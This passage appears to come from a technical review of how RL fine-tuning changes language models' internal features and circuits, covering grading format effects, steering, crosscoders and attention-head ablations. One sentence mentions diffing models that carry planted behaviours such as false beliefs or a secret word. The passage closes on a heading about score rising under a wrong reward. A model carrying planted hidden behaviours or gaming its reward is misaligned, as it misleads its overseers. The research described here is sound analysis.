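Drift was greatest near the output. In separate SAEs trained at five depths, the largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, 0.017 at layer 20, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Only the trend is informative, because these values aren't comparable with those in the main analysis, where the operator feature alone moved by 0.16 to 0.81 depending on the run. Like a successful patch at a late layer, the trend doesn't show which weights RL changed. Near the output, a feature is often little more than a preference for certain next tokens, so line breaks and delimiters are likely to appear in an analysis of layer 27 whatever else RL has done.

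The main drift measurements are also limited because they use only the activation at the last token. At the last token of a prompt, the model produces the start of its answer, and Wang and colleagues found the largest differences between base and RL models there. Features that matter only during a calculation 200 tokens later could change without much effect on the average drift.

### Three ways to grade the same answer

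The reward in these runs was 1 only if the final number was correct and the model had put it inside answer tags or a box. For example, on one school word problem about DVDs, the model before RL reached the correct answer, 7, but got no credit because it wrote the answer without tags. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the tags.

Du and colleagues therefore graded every answer in three ways. Strict accuracy, like the reward, requires a correct answer in the right wrapper. Lenient accuracy does not require the wrapper and, if there is none, takes the last number in the text as the answer. The tag rate is the share of answers with a valid wrapper, whether or not they are correct.

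They then steered the original model by adding the decoder directions of the strengthened features at layer 27, at four strengths:

| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Steering, strength 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steering, strength 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steering, strength 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
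| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The published confidence intervals correspond to 120 test problems. On strict accuracy, the model got 6 right before RL, 23 with the best steering and 21 after RL. The difference between 23 and 21 is too small to be meaningful, particularly as 23 is the best of four attempts. The increase from 6 is too large to be luck, and steering in random directions didn't produce the same peak.

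According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain, but none of these columns gives that figure. At strength 10, the recovery fraction is 17/15, or 1.13, for strict accuracy and 1.15 for the tag rate. For lenient accuracy it is 1.75, but this is 7 additional right answers divided by 4, and both numbers are within the noise. Whatever the source of the 80%, RL clearly improved only strict accuracy and the tag rate in this experiment, so the figure shouldn't be read as 80% of an improvement in reasoning.

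A rough calculation separates the two parts of the gain. If getting the answer right and using the wrapper were independent, then:

strict accuracy = lenient accuracy × tag rate

Multiplying lenient accuracy by the tag rate predicts a strict accuracy of 0.025 before RL (0.275 × 0.092) and 0.164 after it (0.308 × 0.533). Raising only the tag rate to its value after RL would give 0.147, and raising only lenient accuracy would give 0.028. The tag rate alone accounts for 87% of the predicted rise, lenient accuracy alone for 2%, and the combination of the two for the rest. The original model's actual strict accuracy is twice the prediction because 6 of its 11 tagged answers were correct. The raw counts still suggest that most of the strict gain came from tagging, since RL added 15 right answers under strict grading and 4 under lenient grading.

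Four other GRPO runs and one REINFORCE run followed the same pattern. Strict accuracy rose by 0.02 to 0.23 on GSM8K and MATH-500, while the change in lenient accuracy ranged from −0.02 to +0.10. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.13 but lenient accuracy by only 0.03, so mainly the answer format carried over to the harder problems.

How much of an RL gain is formatting depends on how the base model already presented its answers. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions outside the subject of their RL training. Standard grading programs look for answers in a box, and for four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the gain they reported came from the RL model boxing its answer while the base model stated it in the text. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain was formatting, because that base model used a box when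 asked. Wu and colleagues had the same problem with a collection of reasoning puzzles, and had to clarify the prompts and accept more answer formats to compare base and RL models fairly. In Wang and colleagues' work on Olmo-3-7B, however, presentation could explain only a few points of a gain of more than 30.

### What is left after formatting

RL can also improve the model's mathematics if it runs long enough. Progress seemed to stop in the main run because a schedule gradually reduced the size of the updates. Du and colleagues restarted from that plateau and trained for 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size. In that evaluation, lenient accuracy was 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model, strict accuracy rose from 0.050 to 0.408, and the tag rate reached 0.983. The original model would have scored 0.300 on strict accuracy if it had put all its correct answers in tags,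 so formatting accounts for about 70% of the strict gain even in this run. The other 30% comes from 13 more correct answers out of 120, which is probably a real improvement but could partly be chance.

Worked examples in the prompt give another estimate of what RL adds. In a separate evaluation with a different protocol, Du and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
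|---|---|---|
| Before RL, no examples | 0.396 | 0.360 |
| Before RL, with examples | 0.748 | 0.452 |
| After RL, no examples | 0.760 | 0.614 |
| After RL, with examples | 0.732 | 0.450 |

On GSM8K, the examples recover 97% of the RL gain without any training. On MATH-500 they recover only 36%, so RL adds something there that the examples don't. This may not be better reasoning, because the RL model loses its whole advantage when it is also given the examples. Perhaps the examples push it back into a shorter or less suitable style of answer.

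Du and colleagues tested whether RL had made any problems newly solvable. They took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right after it when the model always chose its most likely token. When they sampled from the original model instead, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, and solved each one at least once in 64 tries, so it could already solve them before RL. But these are school problems, which makes this an easy case for the view that RL only elicits abilities the model already has.

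The ablation result from the same work, mentioned earlier as an example of the AND pattern, compares arithmetic features with formatting features. Du and colleagues selected arithmetic features that met four conditions, including being active in the original model's rare correct answers and being stronger after RL. Ablating these features in the RL model lowered lenient accuracy from 0.358 to 0.242 on GSM8K and from 0.208 to 0.117 on MATH-500. Ablating a set of formatting features changed lenient accuracy by 0.008, or one problem in 120. Without its arithmetic features, the model still wrote solutions that looked orderly but contained wrong numbers. Its scores on logic puzzles and general knowledge hardly changed.

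Holding these arithmetic features at a chosen level in the original model added at most 0.06 to its accuracy, compared with about 0.34 from RL, a recovery fraction of about 0.18. The gain may be small because the features fade as the original model writes a solution, whereas they stay active in the RL model. So, unlike the features that produce the wrapper, the arithmetic features can't be transplanted this way. The ablation deleted the arithmetic features instead of restoring their level from before RL, so it doesn't show how much of RL's gain came from strengthening them.

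### Looking for features that RL creates

Strengthening existing features is compatible with elicitation, but a new feature would count against it. New features are hard to recognise in a real language model because nobody has a list of the features that were there before. An SAE column that is inactive before RL and active afterwards might represent a new feature, an old one that this set of prompts didn't trigger before, or a mixture of several old ones. The SAE may also have no column for a new feature that is rarely active, especially if its dictionary misses half the variance.

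Du and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark to get around this. Its features are known by construction, so the features that the SAE identifies as new can be checked against a correct answer. In their abstract, they present the benchmark as a test of whether RL can instil new features, but they give no result from it there, and they base their conclusion about elicitation on the mathematics runs. The benchmark is best seen as a check on the method. A new feature appearing in an artificial setting would show that RL can create one and that a frozen SAE can find it, but not how often this happens when RL trains a real model on mathematics.

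The features found in the mathematics runs also depend somewhat on the type of SAE. Du and colleagues trained five types on the same activations and compared the directions that RL strengthened most. The directions from the three types that limit the number of active features had a cosine similarity of about 0.30, well above the 0.05 expected for random directions but far below the 0.7 at which Paulo and Belrose count two features as the same. But in all five types, RL strengthened formatting features and weakened content features.

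### RL and supervised training compared by feature

Finding that RL changes few features would be more informative if another kind of training changed many. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, one with RL (GRPO) and the other with supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MATH-500 rose from 26.0% to 77.0% with RL and to 68.4% with supervised training. The difference was larger outside mathematics. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the same model's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with RL and fell to 51.8% with supervised training.

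To compare features, Shi and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of two or three models at once. After both supervised training and RL, most features belonged about equally to the original and the trained model. Supervised training produced many features almost exclusive to one of the two, while RL produced very few. The RL result agrees with Du and colleagues' finding of small drift. The usual penalty for departing from the original model can't explain it, because Shi and colleagues had switched that penalty off.

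However, the supervised run used a learning rate 50 times as high as the RL run's. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and larger updates would probably disturb more features whatever the training signal. These rates are normal for the two methods, so the comparison fairly reflects what happens in practice, but it is weak evidence about whether RL inherently disturbs fewer features.

Shi and colleagues also report that the 50 most distinctive features changed almost completely from one RL checkpoint to the next, but stayed largely the same during supervised training. They interpret this as RL continually reorganising the model's features. But they trained a separate crosscoder at every checkpoint, and they warn that the same feature number can refer to different features in different crosscoders. Since RL produces so few distinctive features, its top 50 may also consist largely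 of ordinary ones that happened to rank high in one crosscoder. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by using a frozen dictionary, and found that most of the strengthening was finished by step 50.

The paper's main claim is that a few features cause the improvement outside mathematics. For each of five question-answering tests, Shi and colleagues took the questions that only the RL model got right, not the original model, and looked for features that were more active in the RL model at the last token. Fifty features met the threshold on all five tests for Qwen3-4B, and 16 did for Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models get 14% to 46% of the selected questions wrong. Setting them to a high fixed value made the original models get 12.5% to 56% right. On two other tests, which were not used to choose the features, the effects ranged from 12% to 33%.

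These percentages look strong partly because of how the questions were selected. The original model scores 0% on them by definition and the RL model 100%, so any disturbance can only raise the first score and lower the second. If an intervention merely made the original model drop its wrong choice and pick another at random, the model would be right a third of the time on questions with four options. On the three four-option tests in this set, the gains for Qwen3-4B were 33%, 36% and 38%. The 56% for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ is harder to explain this way, but Shi and colleagues report no test with random features.

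Results on one of the five tests suggest that the method can find "generalization" features where RL brought no gain. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before RL and 76.1% after it. RL still changed some answers from wrong to right, while changing others from right to wrong, and raising the chosen features corrected 24% of the questions that RL had fixed. Qwen3-4B improved from 20.1% to 50.5%, but guessing among five options would give 20%. A model that can answer 78.5% of science questions probably has more common sense than that. As with the missing answer tags, it may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the required form.

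## One feature for tool calls

Shi and colleagues raised 16 to 50 features together to reproduce part of an RL gain. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) report a large effect from one feature. They studied tool calling, in which a model writes a structured request, such as a search query, for another program to carry out. When they amplified the feature in a model trained with RL to call tools, the share of its answers that named an available tool rose by 65 percentage points. This shows that amplifying one feature can make an RL-trained model call tools more often, which is weaker than the title's claim that RL-induced tool use is localized to a single feature.

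### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder reads the activations of two models on the same text and describes both with one list of features. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a variant of the sparse autoencoder. With the TopK rule, which keeps only the most active features, it computes:

f = TopK(E_A h_A + E_B h_B + b)

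ĥ_A = D_A f + c_A

ĥ_B = D_B f + c_B

Here h_A and h_B are the two models' activations at the same layer and token, and b, c_A and c_B are constants. Each feature has one strength in f but two directions, a column of D_A for model A and a column of D_B for model B. Training makes both reconstructions as accurate as possible. The relative length of a feature's two directions indicates which model it belongs to:

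share belonging to A = |d_A| / (|d_A| + |d_B|)

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means it helps reconstruct only model A. Lindsey and colleagues used a million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model. Each model had between four and five thousand features that the other lacked, and most of those had no obvious meaning.

The base model may represent a concept even if the feature's direction in that model is very short. The original training loss penalizes the length of each feature's direction in each model, so shrinking one direction to zero can lower the loss even when that model represents the concept weakly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that training with this loss often made concepts wrongly appear unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, a small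 Google model. Their check, Latent Scaling, measures more accurately how much each feature is present in either model. Limiting the number of active features, instead of penalizing length, reduces the problem.

Crosscoders also tend to miss features that belong to only one model. A shared feature lowers the error for both models, so training favours shared features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the dedicated-feature crosscoder to counter this. It divides the dictionary before training into features for A only, features for B only and shared features. The A-only features have their B directions fixed at zero and receive no training signal from B's reconstruction error. The architecture therefore forces every feature in the A-only block to be exclusive to A.

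### The two models

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) trained the RL model for *ToolRL*, using GRPO on 4,000 examples without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Their reward gives an answer 1 point for having the required sections in the right order, and between −3 and 3 points for how closely its tool names, parameter names and parameter values match a reference call.

Shportko and colleagues compare this model with Qwen2.5-3B, the base model. But Qian and colleagues report that they started RL from the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, so the comparison probably covers instruction tuning as well as RL. The instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model could already call tools. It scored 33.0% on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test, before RL and 53.0% after. A feature that separates the RL model from the base model could therefore have appeared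 during either instruction tuning or RL.

### Reconstruction alone changes the score

Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders. Twelve were ordinary, and 36 had dedicated features, with 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary reserved for each model. Each crosscoder had 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 45, 90 or 160 could be active at once. The training texts were about 40,000 web samples and 40,000 tool-use samples. One of the crosscoders, *cc-D8k-nol1-k45*, used only the last token of each text, at layer 13 of the models' 36, according to its description on Hugging Face. That makes about 80,000 pairs of activations, some of them repeats, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on 100 million.

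The first test replaced the model's own activation with the crosscoder's reconstruction. The main score, tool correctness, is the share of answers that name a tool roughly matching any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request or the parameters are right. On 100 prompts, the RL model's score rose from 19% to an average of 50.1% across 48 crosscoders. It rose with every crosscoder, by 7 to 64 points.

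This result is strange because a reconstruction is an imperfect copy and shouldn't contain more information about tools than the original. Shportko and colleagues suggest that keeping only the most active features filters out noise. Alternatively, the crosscoder may pull every activation towards a typical tool-calling state because half of its training data was tool examples. More accurate reconstructions didn't produce larger gains (the correlation between error and gain was 0.08), which fits either explanation. Repeating the test with a crosscoder trained only on web text would help distinguish between the two.

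The plain base model's tool correctness rose from 0% to 6.8% when its activations went through the crosscoder, which Shportko and colleagues call "capability spillover". The base model named tools in ordinary prose but never produced the required format with any of the 48 crosscoders. Shportko and colleagues infer that shared features encode some of the choice of tool, while features specific to the RL model encode the format. A simpler explanation is that naming one tool from a list is much easier than writing an exact template. The encoder also sums inputs from both models, and the paper doesn't specify what the RL model's input was during this test. If it was the RL model's own activation, the crosscoder was passing information about tools directly from the RL model to the base model.

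### Amplifying one feature

To find features to steer, Shportko and colleagues looked for those that were active on at least 30% of tool texts and at most 10% of web texts, and ranked them by how well they separated the two. In the dedicated-feature crosscoder that they used for the main result, seven of the 819 features reserved for the RL model were available for steering. They then changed the RL model's activation as follows:

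h′ = h + (α − 1) × f_i × d_i

Here f_i is the feature's current activation and d_i is its direction in the RL model. At α = 32, the setting used for the main result, this adds 31 times the feature's existing contribution. If the feature is inactive, this adds nothing. The table gives the largest gain in tool correctness, in percentage points, across the values of α tried on 40 prompts.

| Features amplified | RL-only | Shared | Ordinary crosscoder |
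|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 32.5 | 47.5 |
| 2 | 65.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 |
| 3 | 62.5 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |
| 33 | – | – | 70.0 |
| 38 | – | 62.5 | – |

Shportko and colleagues emphasise that the ordinary crosscoder needs 33 features to reach its peak of 70 points, but it gets 47.5 points from one feature and 57.5 from two, and its scores go up and down as more are added. One prompt counts for 2.5 points, so the difference between 65 and 70 is two prompts. The 95% intervals for the best single features, 48 to 82 points and 27 to 68, also overlap. Across 30 matched combinations of feature count and strength, the two kinds of crosscoder did equally well on average. Each figure is the best of several attempts, and Shportko and colleagues note that they haven't repeated the best settings on fresh prompts.

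One feature added at least 35 points at seven of the nine layers tested, and the other two layers had no suitable features. The effect is therefore not specific to layer 13. As with Sinii and colleagues' steering vectors, success at so many layers doesn't show where RL changed the model.

### More tool calls, or better ones?

In the printed example, the prompt lists seven functions for handling lists and text but seems to contain no user request. Without steering, the RL model responds with a request for clarification. With the feature amplified, it makes up a user request to split the numbers 1 to 5 into groups of two, then calls the right function for it. The scoring treats the first response as a failure and the second as a complete success.

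The first answer is better. Qian and colleagues present this kind of restraint as a strength of their training and give an example in which the model asks for the name of a film before booking a ticket. If many of the test prompts lacked a request, that would help explain why the RL model starts at only 19%, and steering may largely be suppressing its tendency to ask. The 200-token limit on answers may also have cut some off before they reached a tool call.

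The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the 100-prompt test, the plain base model scored 0% and the RL model 19%, so all the training between them added 19 points. Amplifying the feature in the RL model adds more than three times as much, so it clearly does something that RL alone did not do. This increase is not a recovery fraction, because the intervention starts from the RL model.

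Shportko and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their limitations. They write that their measure captures the model's tendency to make tool calls, and that they don't claim RL gave the base model an ability it completely lacked. They also didn't look for a prompt that would bring out the base model's best tool use.

The steering experiment has no control with random directions of the same size. It does include features reserved for the base model, but these have no direction in the RL model, so amplifying them adds a vector of zeros and changed nothing at any setting. This can only check that the code works, which is how Shportko and colleagues describe it. A useful control would amplify RL-only features that are equally strong on these prompts but have no apparent connection with tools.

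### How exclusive is the feature?

The architecture also explains the clean separation between RL-only features and the rest. On a two-dimensional map of the feature directions, RL-only features form their own region, and 98% of an RL-only feature's nearest neighbours are also RL-only. Shportko and colleagues compared this with an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, labelling the features most skewed towards the RL model. Only 16% of those features' neighbours had the same label, not far above the 10% expected by chance. They rightly attribute the separation to the partition, so it is poor evidence that RL created a separate region of tool features.

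The exclusive features don't hold all the tool information either. When Shportko and colleagues penalised the strength of these features, the average gain from reconstruction fell from 34.8 to 25.8 points for crosscoders that reserved 5% of features for each model, and from 35.2 to 32.0 for those that reserved 10%. They conclude that the penalty pushes tool information into the shared features. The 10% result is fragile because it averages six pairs of crosscoders and would reverse without the one pair that fell from 64 to 25. The steering results are stronger evidence. Steering one shared feature adds 32.5 points and steering 38 shared features adds 62.5, so shared features can produce much of the effect.

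Jiralerspong and Bricken warn about several of these problems. In tests on artificial data, where they knew which concepts belonged to which model, the dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than the ordinary one but usually produced more false positives. On real models, most of the features it identified as exclusive did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied with the size of the reserved blocks and the random initialisation. One of their main features appeared in four of five runs, and some narrower ones appeared in only two or three. They stress that "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, and that the other model may well represent the same concept in another form.

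Their design was meant for models with different architectures. In preliminary tests on a base model and its fine-tuned version, the kind of pair Shportko and colleagues use, it had trouble isolating features. One reason to expect this is that the training objective doesn't stop a concept shared by both models from being learned twice, once in each reserved block. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report another problem with ordinary crosscoders: exclusive features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings.

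For comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, changed what the crosscoder has to learn. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject may alter activations only slightly, so an ordinary crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. The Delta-Crosscoder adds a second loss for the difference between the models:

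delta loss = |(h_A − h_B) − (D_A − D_B) z|²

Here z is the list of feature strengths with all shared features set to zero, so only the other features can explain the difference. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer general prompts and ran both models on both sets of answers, which makes small but systematic differences easier to detect. On ten models with planted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word, their features changed behaviour more than features from earlier crosscoders did. These behaviours are narrower than tool calling, so the method may not work as well for tool calling.

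Checks on individual features matter as much as the new loss. Kassem and colleagues steer each candidate feature in both directions and do the same in the base model. Jiralerspong and Bricken use a separately trained linear map to translate a feature's direction into the other model, then test whether it produces the same behaviour there. Either test would help show whether the base model already has a counterpart of the tool-call feature.

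### The missing removal test

According to an abstract of the tool-call paper on the conference website, the features "causally mediate" tool calling. If so, removing them should reduce tool calling. Shportko and colleagues mention that setting a feature to zero could "in principle" suppress a behaviour, but they report no such experiment. Amplifying a feature can't replace this test, because it may produce more tool calls even if the RL model normally relies on many others.

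Fujisawa and Kondo, in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, ran a removal test on a different RL model, Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics with GRPO. Features specific to either the RL model or its base model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random starts. But in 100 paired comparisons, removing these features had no detectably greater effect on the task than a random change of the same size. That many comparisons could miss a small effect, and tool calling may differ from mathematics. Still, the result shows that a feature can reliably distinguish an RL model from its base model without contributing noticeably to the RL model's improvement.

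To test whether the tool-calling gain passes through one feature, experimenters would first need to compare the RL model with the instruction-tuned model from which RL started, instead of the plain base model. They could then run both models on the same text, replace the RL model's activation along the feature's direction with the earlier model's value at every token, and measure the share of the gain lost. They could also do the reverse, giving the earlier model the RL model's value along that direction at normal strength instead of 32 times that, and measure the share of the gain recovered. Both experiments would need random directions as controls, fresh prompts that contain real requests, some prompts where no tool is suitable, and a grader that checks the parameters. There would be a good case that the gain passes through one feature if the first experiment removed most of the gain, the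 second restored most of it, and the random directions did neither.

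## Attention heads and circuits before and after training

Many attention heads and MLPs can write to the same feature direction, so even clearly tracing an RL gain to one feature wouldn't show which of these components produce it. Circuit studies estimate how much each connection between components matters, both before and after training, and compare the results. Some also restore a component's old version to see what the model loses.

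### Estimating how much each connection matters

Because of the residual stream, researchers can draw a model as a graph in which every attention block or MLP connects to every later one. A model with 28 layers has 56 of these blocks and about 1,600 connections, including those from the input. Treating each attention head separately gives many more.

To measure one connection exactly, an experimenter subtracts the earlier block's output from the later block's input, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the loss rises. The loss here is the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, so it is high when the model finds the text surprising. Every connection needs its own run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them from one forward and one backward pass:

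score(O → H) = −⟨∂L/∂H, O⟩ ≈ L(H − O) − L(H)

H is the later block's input, O is the earlier block's contribution to it, and L is the loss. The gradient ∂L/∂H is the rate at which the loss changes with H. EAP assumes that this rate stays constant as O is removed entirely from H.

The assumption fails when the model is very confident. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, the right one has a logit 10 higher than the other, and a single connection supplies that whole lead. The right token then has a probability of 99.995%, so small changes hardly affect the loss, and EAP estimates that removing the connection would add 0.00045 to it. Removing it would actually cut the probability to 50% and add 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. A connection's score can therefore fall after RL only because the model has become more certain. Plain EAP also misses redundant connections. If either of two connections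 is enough, a small change in one barely affects the loss, so both score near zero.

A variant called EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, reduces the error from confidence. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one, and averages the gradient over m points between the corrupted activations z′ and the clean activations z:

score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), measured at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

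Here L measures how far the model's prediction has moved from its prediction on the clean prompt. In the two-token example, moving from no lead to a lead of 10 in 100 steps gives an estimate of 0.67, close to the true 0.69. But the result now depends on the choice of prompts, since a component that behaves the same way on both prompts scores zero no matter how important it is to the prediction.

### A change across the whole graph

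In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind RL-REPLACE, applied plain EAP to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a model that had gone through supervised training and the same model after further training. The further training used GRPO in two pairs, PPO (the older algorithm from which GRPO derives) in one, and DPO in one.

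Their main measure, activation intensity, is the average absolute EAP score over all connections and questions. They also calculated kurtosis, which measures how much a few extreme scores dominate the distribution and is 0 for a normal distribution. The table gives their results on MATH problems for the longest part of each answer that fit in memory, along with the models' accuracy on MATH.

| Model and further training | Change in intensity | Kurtosis before → after | Accuracy before → after (%) |
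|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +7% | 303 → 189 | 46.2 → 52.6 |
| Mistral, PPO | +13% | 285 → 220 | 29.1 → 32.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, GRPO | +24% | 1,270 → 920 | 88.4 → 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −4% | 849 → 761 | 75.7 → 82.6 |

After PPO or GRPO, intensity rose and the strongest connections dominated less, which suggests that many weaker connections became more important. The pattern of scores also varied more from question to question. Results on GSM8K and a set of college problems were mostly similar, with exceptions when the analysis covered only the first few tokens. After DPO, intensity showed no clear trend, but kurtosis fell and the variation between questions increased a little.

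Zhang, Hao and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training text. PPO and GRPO use answers the model generates during training, which may activate parts of the network that supervised training left nearly inactive, while DPO uses stored pairs of answers, which leave the model less room to explore.

These measurements are evidence for a diffuse change, because an average over every connection would barely move if RL altered only a few weak ones. They don't show that the diffuse change produces the gain in accuracy, since the DPO model improved by 6.9 points on MATH without any rise in intensity. The Mistral model's intensity rose by 13%, but its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points. With only one DPO pair, it is impossible to tell whether the DPO model's intensity didn't rise because of the algorithm, the starting model or the data.

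The choice of questions further weakens the link to accuracy. The analysis includes only questions that both models answered correctly, which makes the comparison fairer but excludes every question on which RL turned a wrong answer into a right one. The loss measures how well each model predicts its own answer, whether or not the reasoning is good. Because each model processes its own text, a higher score could come from a change in the connections or from a change in what the model wrote. Scoring both models on identical answers would separate these two explanations.

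The third measure, the entropy of a histogram of all the scores, seems particularly fragile. For the Mistral pair on MATH, it rose from 0.045 to 0.322 when the analysis covered half of an average answer, but fell from 0.034 to 0.016 when the analysis covered 3%. Entropies this low mean nearly all the connections fall into one bin. If the bins are equally wide, a few very large scores can cause this by stretching the range, so the measure may largely duplicate kurtosis.

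Zhang, Hao and colleagues tested for a causal link by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO at two sampling temperatures. At 0.6, accuracy on GSM8K reached 51.2% and intensity rose clearly in the middle of training. At 1.0, where the sampled answers were more random, accuracy stagnated around 36.5% and intensity rose less. They take this as evidence that the internal changes drive the improvement. But temperature changes the answers the model learns from, so it could affect both accuracy and intensity without either affecting the other. A direct test would be to weaken the strengthened connections in the trained model and measure its accuracy.

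### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, used EAP-IG to look for individual attention heads. They defined each model's circuit as its 5,000 highest-scoring connections. They call a head "emergent" if it is in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same collection of mathematics problems in two ways, and built a circuit every 100 steps using AIME problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added many heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. About half had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. GRPO added far fewer heads, which appeared and disappeared during training. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and the final set was small and overlapped little with the supervised one. They interpret this as a search in which GRPO tries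 out heads and keeps the ones that earn reward.

Some of the turnover could come from using a fixed cutoff, which makes heads seem to appear or vanish when their scores change only slightly. A head near the cutoff may cross it many times. Shi and colleagues' lists of the 50 most distinctive features, which changed almost completely between RL checkpoints, have the same weakness. Building several circuits for one checkpoint from different prompts would show how much turnover to expect when the model doesn't change. The match with the reward is harder to explain as noise, though it comes from comparing two curves over one training run.

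The learning rate may also contribute to the contrast, because in the main runs it was 40 times as high for supervised training as for GRPO. The location of the added heads also varies between models. In Llama-3.2-1B, supervised training again added many lasting heads, but they were spread over the early and middle layers.

Another concern is that the method finds heads that respond to the difference between two ways of starting an answer. For the base model, the clean prompt contains an opening that the base model would write, such as "To determine", and the corrupted prompt contains a reasoning model's opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the trained model, the two are swapped. The heads found this way may well matter, since the opening alone has a large effect on accuracy in Olmo-3-7B, but heads that do the same calculation after either opening will get low scores. Some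 heads may also look new after training only because the clean prompt has changed.

A diffuse change could also produce a small set of emergent heads. If RL slightly strengthened thousands of connections, only the few that had been just below the cutoff would enter the circuit.

### Removing and rescaling the heads

Park and colleagues tested the heads by setting the output of 5 to 10 of them to zero. The table shows accuracy (in %) for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, without RL of their own. AMC is a competition somewhat easier than AIME, GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, served as a comparison.

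| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | From a TriviaQA circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
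| 7B | From a TriviaQA circuit | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score. But the AIME 2024 score fell by only one problem out of 30, and removing heads from the base model's circuit lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the AIME 2024 score by four problems. These results give little reason to think that the emergent heads account for the improvement from distillation.

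The heads that supervised fine-tuning added seem more important, since removing about ten of them sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to near zero. However, removing the TriviaQA heads from the smaller distilled model also reduced every score to zero, and that doesn't show that those heads contain what the model learned from its mathematical training.

Park and colleagues also tried a gentler ablation in a pilot test on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, replacing each head's output with its average instead of zero. AMC accuracy fell from about 60% to about 50% whether they did this to five reasoning heads or five base-model heads. They chose zeroing for the main experiments partly because averaging distinguished the groups so weakly, and because a fair average is hard to define over such varied answers. They therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model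 needs the heads when they are removed completely.

For GRPO, Park and colleagues rescaled the emergent heads from the step-100 circuit in the base model. Training on GSM8K had raised accuracy within 100 to 200 steps from 13.3% to about 20% on AIME 2024, from 38.6% to about 43% on AMC, and from 56% to about 67% on MATH. If strengthening these heads caused the gains, multiplying their output by 1.3 should reproduce some of them. It raised MATH accuracy to 60%, about a third of the gain from training, but lowered accuracy on AIME and AMC. Halving the heads' output should lower accuracy. It did on AIME, to 3.3%, but it raised AMC to about 42% and MATH to 63%, which was more than strengthening the heads did.

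Park and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the heads help on AIME but hurt on the other tasks. But the AIME score changed by only three problems, and MATH accuracy improved whether the heads were strengthened or weakened. On this evidence, GRPO's emergent heads affect the model's answers but don't account for its gain. Restoring the heads' old weights in the GRPO-trained model would test this more directly than scaling them in the base model.

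### When the reward is wrong and the score still rises

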